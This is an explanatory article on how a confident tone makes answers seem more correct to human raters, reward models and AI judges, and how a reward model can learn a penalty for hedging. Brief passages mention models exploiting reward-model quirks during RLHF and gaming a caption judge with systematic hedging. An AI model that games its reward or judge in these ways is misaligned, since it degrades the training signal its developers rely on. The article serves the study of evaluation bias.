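# How a confident tone makes answers seem more correct to human raters, reward models and AI judges

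## Confident and hedged answers, and how they are scored

A language model can express the same answer with more or less confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, a study of how models word their confidence, gives the example of the question "What is the capital of Mauritania?" A model might reply "It's Nouakchott", "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott", or "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". All three replies name the right city, so a grader who marked only correctness would give them the same mark, but they leave the reader with different impressions of how far to trust them.

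In practice, human raters, reward models trained on their ratings, and language models acting as judges often give the hedged reply the lowest score. Developers use these scores to train further models, so a bias toward confident answers in the scores can make those models sound more confident to everyone who uses them.

### Sounding sure and being sure

*Epistemic markers* are words and phrases that show how sure a speaker is. Zhou and colleagues follow linguists in dividing them into *strengtheners*, which express certainty ("I'm sure it's"), and *weakeners* or hedges, which express doubt ("I'm not sure, but maybe"). An answer with no marker is a *plain statement*. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, use "epistemic marker" more narrowly, only for expressions of doubt.

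*Assertiveness* is how sure a text sounds to a reader, whatever the writer's real certainty. Markers such as "certainly" contribute to it, but plain statements usually sound very sure without them. Researchers measure assertiveness by asking people to rate texts, or by getting a language model to imitate those ratings.

The model's internal certainty is harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly, so researchers use indirect measures. They may look at the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer as it generates them (its token probabilities), or ask it the same question ten times and count how often the most common answer appears. Some ask the model to state its certainty as a number, which is easy but the least convincing method, because that number is also generated text.

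*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024), an early study, found almost no connection between how assertive GPT-4's explanations sounded and how certain it rated itself. GPT-4 judged whether political statements were true, explained each verdict and gave an uncertainty score. The researchers fine-tuned a second model on human ratings to score the assertiveness of the explanations. The rank correlation between assertiveness and certainty (1 if the two orderings match, 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.064 in the paper's text and 0.054 in its table.

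That number probably overstates the gap. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite some of the explanations to sound more or less assertive, which alone would pull the correlation towards zero. On GPT-4's original explanations, they found a correlation of 0.3. Their measure of "internal certainty" was also the model's own reported score, rescaled against the right answers, so they were comparing two things the model had written.

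Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, a newer study of models that write out long chains of working before they answer. A judge model scored how decisive each step sounded, and the researchers compared those scores with several estimates of internal confidence. When they resampled each step ten times and counted how often the new version agreed with the original, the correlation across whole chains was 0.104. When they used token probabilities, it was 0.631. How well the wording tracks certainty therefore depends heavily on what counts as certainty. The higher figure may also slightly overstate the match, because token probabilities partly follow the surface wording.

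Still, a model's wording can change much more than its confidence appears to. Gani and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a version fine-tuned on long reasoning texts. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of the wording fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while an estimate of confidence based on the model's hidden states barely changed (0.91 to 0.93).

These studies judge models' hedges by what the words mean to people, but a model could use a word like "perhaps" consistently in its own way. Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by averaging each model's internal confidence (measured by resampling) over all the sentences in which it used a given marker. Even by this more lenient test, the averages for different markers were close together. Their order stayed fairly stable from task to task, but much of that stability came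 from counting "no hedge" as a marker. Without it, the average rank correlation between tasks for Qwen3-32B dropped from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether a model hedges at all seems to be much more informative about its confidence than which hedge it picks.

### From a rating to a training signal

Scoring starts with human raters. Developers sometimes ask them to grade answers on a fixed scale, but comparisons are often easier and more reliable, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of nine answers gives 36 *preference pairs*. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, with the one the rater preferred labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The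 labels are noisy, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

The label also doesn't record why the rater chose an answer. A rater who picks "It's Nouakchott" over the hedged version may have liked its brevity, disliked the hedging, or taken the hedge as a sign that the answer was wrong, and the label is the same in each case. A rater who must choose between two equally correct answers has little to go on except how they are written. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by contrast, people who compared short video clips could mark two as equally good, and the label then counted half for each.

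A *reward model* turns these comparisons into a score. It is usually a language model that developers have altered so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The link between the numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are the scores the reward model gives them, and P is the predicted probability that a rater will prefer A. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. P is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when A scores one point higher, and about 0.88 when A scores two points higher. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the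 other.

Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices that raters made. The loss for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and larger when it scores below. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to every answer to a prompt would change nothing, and a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself.

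Suppose, as an invented example, that raters compare plain correct answers with hedged correct answers and choose the plain one 60% of the time. The score difference that best fits these choices is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The raters' mild and possibly half-conscious preference has become a fixed penalty for hedging, measured in the same units as the penalty for a factual mistake.

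An *AI judge* is a language model that also evaluates answers. It reads one or more of them, along with instructions in ordinary language, and writes a grade or verdict, sometimes with reasons. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as two names for the same thing. A developer can tell a judge to ignore tone, but a standard reward model, which outputs only a number, takes no such instructions and relies on what it learned from its preference pairs.

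*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses the scores to train a language model. Lambert describes three steps: developers first train the model to follow instructions, then collect preference data and train a reward model on it, and finally have the language model generate answers, score them with the reward model, and train the language model to favour answers that score well. In InstructGPT, the last step also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts too far from its starting point, because a model trained this way will otherwise exploit the reward model's quirks.

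After a model's initial training, developers now use several methods, including RLHF, fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, as with a maths problem. Lambert connects RLHF mainly with the style of a model's language, so it is the obvious place to look for the origin of a confident tone.

### Calibration, with ten answers

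A hedge is a claim about how likely an answer is to be right, and anyone can check that claim given enough answers. This is simplest when a model's answer includes an explicit confidence level, as a number or in words, which researchers call *verbalized confidence*. A speaker is *calibrated* if about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level.

The usual measure of failure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Sort the answers into groups with similar stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, write it as

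ECE = Σ_b (|I_b| / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where b runs over the groups, |I_b| is the number of answers in group b, N is the number of answers in all, acc(b) is the share of the group that is right, and conf(b) is the group's average stated confidence. Take a model that answers ten questions, five at 90% and five at 60%:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
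|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.15. On average the stated confidence misses the accuracy by 15 percentage points, in this case always by being too high. (Ten answers make for easy arithmetic and poor evidence: a speaker whose 90% was exactly right would still get at least one of five wrong about 41% of the time.)

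Now take another model that also gets six of the ten right but states 60% every time. Its ECE is zero, and its numbers are useless for deciding which answers to double-check. The inflated numbers in the table at least sort the better answers from the worse. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) ran into this split with 100 conjectures in geometric analysis. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra substantially overestimated its ability to resolve them, yet its confidence was still of some use for picking out the promising ones. (Rewarding a single statement of confidence takes a different tool again, a *proper scoring rule*, which pays best on average when speakers report their true probability.)

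Models' numerical confidence ratings also match their internal certainty poorly. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On classification tasks, the question-by-question correlation between these ratings and token probabilities averaged 0.135.

Scoring a verbal hedge also requires deciding how much confidence it conveys. Terranova and colleagues showed people hedged answers in seven languages and asked for the lowest and highest confidence that each wording might convey. The average range for English was about 23 percentage points, and Japanese readers saw less confidence in the strongest phrases than readers of any other language. Because the same "I think" can be well calibrated for one reader and badly calibrated for another, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic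 Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a hedged statement as a spread of probabilities across readers.

Calibration in this sense compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues call this factual calibration in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026). They distinguish it from faithful calibration, the match between expressed and internal confidence. A model that is internally 60% sure of its answers, says "90%" and is right nine times in ten is factually calibrated but not faithfully calibrated.

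### Bonus, penalty, overlooked error

Suppose a scorer gives "I'm certain it's Nouakchott" two points more than "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". The gap could be a bonus for expressing certainty, a penalty for expressing doubt, or some of each. Scoring the plain statement "It's Nouakchott" helps tell these apart. If it scores as high as the certain version, the whole gap is a penalty for doubt. If it scores as low as the hedged version, the whole gap is a bonus for certainty. A score in between means that both contribute.

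A penalty for doubt would train a model to state everything without hedging, while a bonus for certainty would train it to add "definitely" and "without question" to answers that already had no hedges.

Each effect therefore needs its own test, with the substance of the answer held fixed. The bonus is the score with a strengthener minus the score for the plain statement, and the penalty is the score for the plain statement minus the score with a weakener. Right and wrong answers should be tallied separately, because hedging is a merit when the answer is wrong. A lower score for a hedged answer is not always a mistake. A scorer who doesn't know the capital of Mauritania, but knows that the speaker tends to hedge when wrong, has some reason to trust the hedged answer less. That reason no longer applies when the scorer can check the fact and is asked to mark only correctness.

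A scorer can also miss an error because the text around it sounds confident. "The capital of Mauritania is Nouadhibou" is wrong (Nouadhibou is another Mauritanian city), but it contains no strengthener to reward or weakener to penalize. A scorer that accepts it has missed a mistake, which is a different failing from favoring certain phrases. To test for this, researchers can plant the same error in texts that vary in assertiveness, ask the scorer whether each text is correct, and count how many errors it catches at each level. Asking it to choose between a confident wrong answer and a hedged right one can't show whether it missed the error, because it might spot the error and still penalize the hedge more.

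## How human raters judge confident and hedged answers

When people prefer a confident AI answer, they are using a shortcut they also use with each other every day. Psychologists call it the *confidence heuristic*: listeners take a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. For example, people who know the way to the station usually give directions with less hesitation than people who are guessing, so a lost traveler will usually get there by following the more confident of two passers-by. The heuristic works as long as confident speakers are right more often.

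That condition may not hold for language models, because their wording often matches their internal certainty only loosely. Raters who trust confident answers, which is a sensible habit with people, can therefore end up rewarding wrong answers from AI.

### Where the shortcut works

Thomas and McFadyen introduced the confidence heuristic in 1995 using game theory. Pulford, Colman and colleagues explain it in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018) with two friends, Ava and Ben, choosing between two restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both and thinks one is much better. Ben knows nothing about either, and both friends would rather eat together anywhere than apart. If Ava speaks as confidently as her information warrants, and Ben defers to whoever sounds surer, they will end up at the better restaurant even if Ava never explains why she prefers it.

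The model works only if speakers' confidence is proportional to what they know, listeners find confidence persuasive, and both want the same thing. A used-car dealer may well know more about the car than the customer, but the customer has good reason to ignore the dealer's confidence.

Pulford and colleagues tested this with 56 students in pairs. Each student had a police-style composite picture of a suspect and the same nine photographs to match it to. One partner's composite was a good likeness of the target, and the other's didn't look much like anyone. They could talk for two minutes but couldn't show each other their pictures. They earned 40p each if both chose the target, 20p each if they agreed on a wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed. In a pilot study, people working alone from the poor composites had chosen the target 7% of the time. In the experiment, students with poor composites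 chose it 60% of the time after talking to their better-informed partners.

In an easier task, comparing the sizes of shapes, the partner with stronger evidence prevailed in 86% of trials and the partner with weaker evidence in 8%. The effect was about as strong when pairs typed messages as when they sat face to face. It apparently doesn't depend on tone of voice or eye contact, so it could plausibly carry over to a chatbot's written answers.

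The heuristic worked under good conditions in these experiments. The students had every reason to be honest, and they could describe what they saw (often ears and hairstyles), so confidence wasn't the only thing that persuaded their partners. To find out whether confidence can mislead people, researchers have to vary it separately from accuracy.

### What happens when confidence is unearned

In three experiments, Price and Stone (2004, *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*) showed college students two fictional financial advisers' estimates of how likely several stocks were to go up. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought that this adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had been right about the direction of more stocks.

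*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that confidence does not always make eyewitnesses more credible. According to the magazine The Psychologist, participants in one experiment compared two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible. The researchers concluded that people care about calibration, so a mistake damages a witness's credibility more if the witness was confident about it.

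Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that whether people fall for unearned confidence or punish it depends on how easily they can find out whether the speaker was right. They had 184 participants estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen full-length pictures. The adviser was about 95% confident on average for some participants and about 30% confident for others. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong by at least two ten-pound weight bands, and participants learned the true weight each time. Under these conditions, confidence helped the accurate advisers, while the confident but inaccurate ones got low credibility ratings.

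In a second study, Sah and colleagues withheld the feedback or made participants pay for it. Confident advisers then swayed participants whether or not their advice was accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying data on an adviser's past performance when the adviser sounded more confident. This is probably the most worrying result for anyone who collects ratings of AI answers, because it means a confident tone can discourage the checking that would expose a mistake.

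Raters who label preference pairs don't normally find out which answer was right, so a model that sounds sure but is often wrong can keep its credibility with them much longer than the confident witness did.

### Some hedges cost more than others

The adviser experiments varied the advisers' confidence but didn't separate doubt about oneself from doubt about the outcome. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) separated the two in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of the studies, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games after reading advice based on betting markets, so the advice was always good. Some advisers expressed doubt about themselves, for instance by putting "I am not sure, but I think" before a prediction that the Chicago Cubs would win. Others sounded sure of themselves but gave uncertain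 forecasts, such as a 57% chance of a Cubs win.

Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said they weren't sure, but they didn't mind advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said which side was "more likely" to win. In one later study, more than 80% of participants chose an adviser who gave approximate chances over one who made unqualified predictions, according to results quoted in an economics blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022). Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) notes one exception, the word "probably", which participants disliked even from an adviser who otherwise sounded confident. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later added confidence intervals to numerical estimates. In all but one of the studies they describe, this made people, if anything, more likely to choose the adviser's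 forecast over their own.

In *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, Oba and Berger looked more closely at the choice of hedge. They offered participants two articles to read for the same pay and showed them a recommendation for the longer one, supposedly from an earlier participant. The recommendation said either "This will be a great article" or a hedged version of it. The table shows their results alongside those from the sports forecasts.

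| Wording | Setting | Compared with a plain statement |
|---|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but…" | Sports forecast | Rated worse |
| "…will probably win" | Sports forecast | Rated worse |
| "I am X% confident that…" | Sports forecast | Rated about the same |
| "There is a 57% chance that…" | Sports forecast | Rated better |
| "I am very confident that…" | Sports forecast | Rated better |
| "I guess…" | Article | 20% followed the advice, against 63% |
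| "Looks like…" | Article | 44% followed the advice, against 68% |
| "Looks to me like…" | Article | 63% followed the advice, against 68% |
| "I believe…" | Article | 63% followed the advice, against 63% |

The table shows a penalty for doubt in both settings and with several wordings, but a bonus for certainty with only one phrase in one study. The results for "I believe" and "Looks to me like" do not rule out a penalty for those phrases, because Oba and Berger had only about 37 people per group and could have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points.

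Oba and Berger think hedges affect persuasion by changing how confident the speaker sounds. One group rated how persuasive 26 hedged sentences about a barbecue grill were, and another rated how confident the speaker sounded. Once they controlled for confidence, the type of hedge no longer made a significant difference to persuasion. Hedges with "I" or "me" sounded more confident, perhaps because the speaker was taking responsibility for the claim. The personal form seems to have the opposite effect when the speaker expresses outright certainty, judging by the title of *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024).

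The effect of confident wording also depends on who is speaking. Oba and Berger asked people to imagine that someone had told them a used car was in good shape. When the speaker was a mechanic they trusted, "almost certainly" was more persuasive than "it feels like" (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale). When the speaker knew little about cars, the wording made no difference (3.64 against 3.68).

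Experts are sometimes more persuasive when they admit doubt. Scientific American's *The Upside of Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which readers liked a restaurant better when an expert critic admitted he was not completely confident in his four-star rating. The proposed explanation is that readers expect experts to be sure, so the doubt surprised them and they read the review more carefully. Careful reading helps only if the review contains good arguments, so doubt would not help a one-line tip about a used car, which contains none.

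It's hard to say how much of this applies to a chatbot answering a factual question. Everyone knows that the outcome of a game is uncertain, so a flat prediction sounds a bit like bluster, and a probability sounds like the work of someone who has studied the odds. But people can simply know the capital of Mauritania, so "There's a 57% chance it's Nouakchott" might sound like an admission of ignorance. The sports experiments can't rule that out. "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" uses a kind of hedge that people marked down even in the sports forecasts.

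### Missed errors in assertive AI answers

All these experiments asked people how much they trusted or followed a speaker. People who rate AI answers often have a narrower job, such as deciding whether an answer contains a factual error, and could in principle do it without being swayed by tone. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether tone affects such judgments, and they knew of no earlier work on this question for AI answers.

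The first experiment tested what goes into an overall rating. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts (most written by language models, some by people) from 1 to 5 for quality, and another group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

The error marks also had problems. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but should have been no less factual than the rest, yet raters marked them as less factual. Raters seem to let their general impression of an answer affect how they judge its facts, which would allow tone to affect that judgment too.

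For the main experiment, Hosking and colleagues used five language models, including Llama 2 13B Chat, to write 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They varied the tone with hidden instructions to respond either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two more instructions varied the complexity of the language, and some answers had no added instruction. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the answers' quality, marked their errors, and scored their assertiveness and complexity. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

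An appendix gives the share of answers with factual errors, leaving out the answers that raters had marked as refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the authors | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5 |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16 |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22 |

The authors found more errors in the more assertive answers, while crowdworkers found fewer. Crowdworkers marked errors in the authoritative answers at about one eleventh of the authors' rate. The pattern was similar for answers that misrepresented information in the prompt, with the gap between the two groups growing from 6 points in the uncertain answers to 17 in the authoritative ones. Crowdworkers also marked fewer errors in answers that other raters had scored as more assertive, whether or not a hidden instruction had produced the tone.

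The instructions told raters to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but the raters had little time to do so, or at least little reason to take longer. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for each pair of answers checked for errors, and median pay came to over £13 an hour, so a typical rater must have spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers.

### How far to trust that experiment

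The authors' error rates are based on few answers. The 300 examples come to about 60 for each of the five conditions, and the percentages in the table are consistent with 6 errors in 48 uncertain answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 authoritative ones. The gap between crowdworkers and authors is 17 points wider for authoritative answers than for uncertain ones, with a margin of error of about 15 points by a rough calculation from those counts. There is probably a real difference between the two extremes, but its size is very uncertain. The differences between either extreme and the ordinary answers could easily be chance, so the experiment can't settle whether an authoritative tone made the raters less vigilant or an uncertain one made them more so.

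Crowdworkers also marked more errors in the uncertain answers than in the ordinary ones, although the authors found fewer. The crowdworkers may have been more alert and caught more of the real errors, or the nervous tone may have made them suspicious, so that they marked correct statements as wrong. The table gives only overall rates, not whether crowdworkers and authors marked the same answers, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

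The hidden instructions also changed more than tone. The one asking for uncertainty raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues reasonably left out the refusals, but the remaining uncertain answers may therefore respond to a different, perhaps easier, mix of prompts. These answers also tended to be shorter, and Hosking and colleagues suggest they contained fewer errors simply because they made fewer factual claims.

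In one of their examples, the two answers differed in content as well as tone. When they asked Cohere's Command 52B model how to make sloe gin, the authoritative version gave a recipe. The uncertain version said that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater who doesn't mind hedging may still prefer the first answer because it has the recipe.

The "experts" were Hosking and colleagues themselves, who say that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. They knew what they were testing, and the tone of an answer would often have revealed which instruction had produced it. They could have been harder on the authoritative answers without meaning to be. The authoritative tone could also have fooled them, in which case the true gap is even larger.

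The crowdworkers' marks would be unbiased, though, only if the authoritative answers contained considerably fewer factual errors than the uncertain ones. The authors instead found about twice the error rate in the authoritative answers. Their check was small and imperfect, but it makes unbiased marking unlikely, so the basic finding that raters miss more errors in assertive answers probably holds.

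The link with overall quality is harder to interpret. Quality correlated strongly with assertiveness (0.68) and less so with complexity (0.53). Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may sound more assertive because they are good. The wording of the question makes this more likely, since raters scored how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and the prompt more or less asked for a persuasive product description. The average quality scores are more informative. Uncertain answers scored lowest, while authoritative ones scored only slightly higher than ordinary ones. Raters seem to have penalized doubt much more than they rewarded certainty, although evasive answers like the one about gin must account for some of the penalty.

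### When raters can see the right answer

A cleaner test of raters changes only the markers of confidence or doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER that does this, mainly to test AI judges. Its question-answering part starts with 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing gave to trivia and search questions. GPT-4o added a strengthener or a weakener to each one, using phrases that language models often produce, and human annotators checked that the results sounded natural. One answer about a television series begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names the character and the actor without further hedging.

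The researchers also gave the task to nine human annotators, who could compare each reply with a reference answer. Tone made practically no difference to their accuracy, which was 87.3% on answers with strengtheners, 87.3% on plain statements and 87.0% on hedged answers.

Overall accuracy could hide a bias against hedged answers, because raters who judge them more strictly reject more wrong answers as well as more right ones. These effects would be unlikely to cancel out here, because about 85% of the answers in EMBER's question-answering set are right. If the human test had a similar mix, annotators who became ten percentage points more likely to reject any hedged answer would have lost 8.5 points of overall accuracy by rejecting right answers and gained 1.5 by rejecting wrong ones. Accuracy would have dropped by 7 points, whereas it actually dropped by 0.3.

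The obvious explanation for the contrast with Hosking and colleagues is that tone matters when raters can't easily check the facts. A rater who sees "Watson" and "Crick" on the screen as the reference answer can judge a reply about who discovered the structure of DNA without considering how sure it sounds. But a rater with under three minutes to judge a page of instructions for making sloe gin has little time to check them and may rely on tone instead. Sah and colleagues found the same with their weight-guessing advisers, and theirs is the only one of these experiments in which the researchers varied how easy it was to check.

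The explanation is plausible, but the two AI studies differ in other ways that could also explain why tone mattered in one and not the other. EMBER's annotators judged short answers to factual questions, while the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' earlier study looked for several kinds of error in whole summaries and guides. EMBER's researchers added a phrase to existing answers, but Hosking and colleagues had the models write new ones, which changed the content as well. A better test would show raters the same answers with and without markers, give only some raters a reference answer, and check whether the markers affect those raters less.

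Having a reference answer doesn't stop every kind of scorer from penalizing hedging. EMBER's AI judges had the same reference answers as the human annotators, and some still marked hedged answers down heavily.

Raters may also do better if they pay more attention to the facts. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, people who checked for errors also gave an overall quality score, and their scores followed the errors more closely than did those of people who rated only quality. Looking for errors apparently led raters to give them more weight. Raters who pick the better of two long answers without a reference answer or a list of errors to look for don't get this help.

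## How reward models come to penalize uncertainty

A reward model's score for a hedged answer depends on the preference pairs in its training data and on what the underlying language model had already learned about hedges. If hedged answers lose slightly more often than they win in those pairs, the reward model learns to penalize hedging. Researchers have found that hedged answers lose slightly more often in public preference data, and they have found much larger penalties in trained reward models, but they have mostly examined one model's training data and other models' scores.

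### From labels to points

Take again the invented raters who chose a plain answer over an equally correct hedged one 60% of the time. Write d for the plain answer's score minus the hedged answer's score. The average loss over these pairs is

L(d) = −0.6 log sigmoid(d) − 0.4 log sigmoid(−d)

The first term falls as d grows, and the second rises. The slope of the whole curve is sigmoid(d) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest where sigmoid(d) equals 0.6, which gives the familiar penalty of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. Other splits work the same way:

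| How often the hedged answer loses | Reward for hedging |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 52% | −0.08 |
| 55% | −0.20 |
| 60% | −0.41 |
| 75% | −1.10 |
| 95% | −2.94 |

How much harm a penalty of 0.41 does depends on how many points a correct answer earns. Suppose the facts are easy to check, and raters choose a right answer over a wrong one 80% of the time when both are plain. Being right is then worth ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, and a hedged right answer still beats a plain wrong one by 0.98. Now suppose the facts are hard to check and the right answer wins only 55% of the time. Being right is worth 0.20 points, and the hedged right answer ends up 0.20 points *below* the plain wrong one. These raters prefer right answers to wrong ones, but the reward model trained on their choices can still rank the error first. (The sums assume that the points for correctness and for hedging simply add up, which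 a neural network doesn't guarantee.)

The score also doesn't show how divided the raters were. They picked the hedged answer four times in ten, but a developer who generates both versions and keeps the higher-scoring one will keep the unhedged one every time.

### Hedges in the training data

Zhou and colleagues looked for a bias against uncertainty in four public datasets used to train a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. Two came from OpenAI, one comparing web-researched answers and the other comparing summaries. The third, from Anthropic, covers helpfulness and harmlessness. The fourth is a "synthetic" set of answers to instructions, so its labels may not all reflect human choices.

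Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, and strengtheners in 2.72% and 2.95%. Both differences are small but statistically significant. A preference for certainty should have made strengtheners more common in the chosen texts, but they were slightly less common.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the types of text in pairs. Raters preferred plain texts to hedged ones by 9%, and texts with strengtheners to hedged ones by 8%. The researchers concluded that raters had a bias against doubt and none in favor of certainty. But raters also preferred plain texts to texts with strengtheners by 9%. Given these equal 9% margins, hedged texts and texts with strengtheners should have tied. The three comparisons use different pairs of texts, so other differences between the texts probably affected the results. The audit is good evidence that these datasets contain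 no bonus for certainty, and somewhat weaker evidence of a special penalty for doubt.

The preference for plain texts is slight on either reading. Even if "9%" means that plain texts won 54.5% of the comparisons and lost 45.5%, the penalty under the pairwise formula is only 0.18 points.

Raters may favor unhedged answers simply because hedged ones are worse, without disliking hedging itself. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of language models' errors, found that 64.0% of the answers that models hedged without being asked were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the unhedged ones. Suppose a rater ignores tone, always picks a right answer over a wrong one, and chooses at random when both are right or both are wrong. Given one hedged and one unhedged answer with those error rates, this rater would pick the unhedged one about 62% of the time, which is a larger tilt than the one in the audit.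 That estimate is probably too high for real pairs, because two answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, and models' error rates were surely different when developers collected the older datasets. Still, raters who judged only correctness could have produced the whole tilt in the audit.

The labels don't include the raters' reasons, so in either case the reward model could learn to penalize hedging and then give the next hedged answer a lower score even if it is right.

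How much a reward model penalizes uncertainty also depends on the grading criteria developers choose. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that grades honesty from 1 to 5. A confident answer that is entirely wrong gets 1, an unconfident wrong answer gets 2, and "I don't know" gets 3. Preference pairs built from these grades would favor hedged wrong answers over confident wrong ones.

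Some developers penalize hedging on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write image captions, allows each caption a number of uncertain phrases that increases with the caption's length. Each phrase over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it to 61% of its original value. The penalty is meant to stop models from gaming the judge with systematic hedging, presumably because a claim that something "may be" in the picture is hard to mark as false.

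### Scores for opening phrases and confidence ratings

Zhou and colleagues also tested the OpenAssistant reward model itself. They gave it 183 questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" and had it score 30 opening phrases that language models often use, such as "I think it's", as responses. The average scores were 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for those expressing certainty (strengtheners) and −1.86 for those expressing uncertainty (weakeners).

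By these numbers, openings that express doubt score 5.9 points lower than plain ones, and strengtheners score 3.2 points lower. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.9 points means that raters would choose the plain opening over the doubtful one more than 99% of the time, which is far from the split in the training data. The lower score for strengtheners is also odd, because when Zhou and colleagues showed people similar openings, people were willing to rely on the plain ones 86% of the time and on the strengtheners 89% of the time.

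The probe has a serious weakness because its responses stop before giving an answer. A reward model may score an incomplete sentence such as "I'm certain it's" in ways that have little to do with confidence. Many common weakeners, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", also sound like the start of a refusal, and with no city after them they more or less are refusals.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, used complete answers instead. They started from RewardBench, a standard set of prompts for testing reward models, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. They added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10, then attached random numbers to the existing answers, from 7 to 10 for "high" confidence and from 0 to 3 for "low". In one example, the rejected answer to a question about detailing a car ends with "Confidence: 2."

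They ran the test in four conditions:

| Answers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected, with no confidence ratings | The chosen answer usually scored higher |
| Chosen with low confidence, rejected with high confidence | The rejected answer won much more often than before |
| The same chosen answer with high and with low confidence | High confidence scored higher |
| The same rejected answer with high and with low confidence | High confidence scored higher |

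The main results cover two models. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B is an ordinary reward model, while Tulu-2-DPO-7B is a language model trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Such a model still implies a score for every answer, based on how much more probable the answer is under it than under a reference model, usually the same model before preference training.

In the last two conditions only the number changes, so the quality of the answer can't explain the result. The last one is the most telling, because a good answer arguably deserves high confidence and a bad one doesn't. ("Rejected" only means the worse of two answers, though, so some of these answers may have been perfectly correct.)

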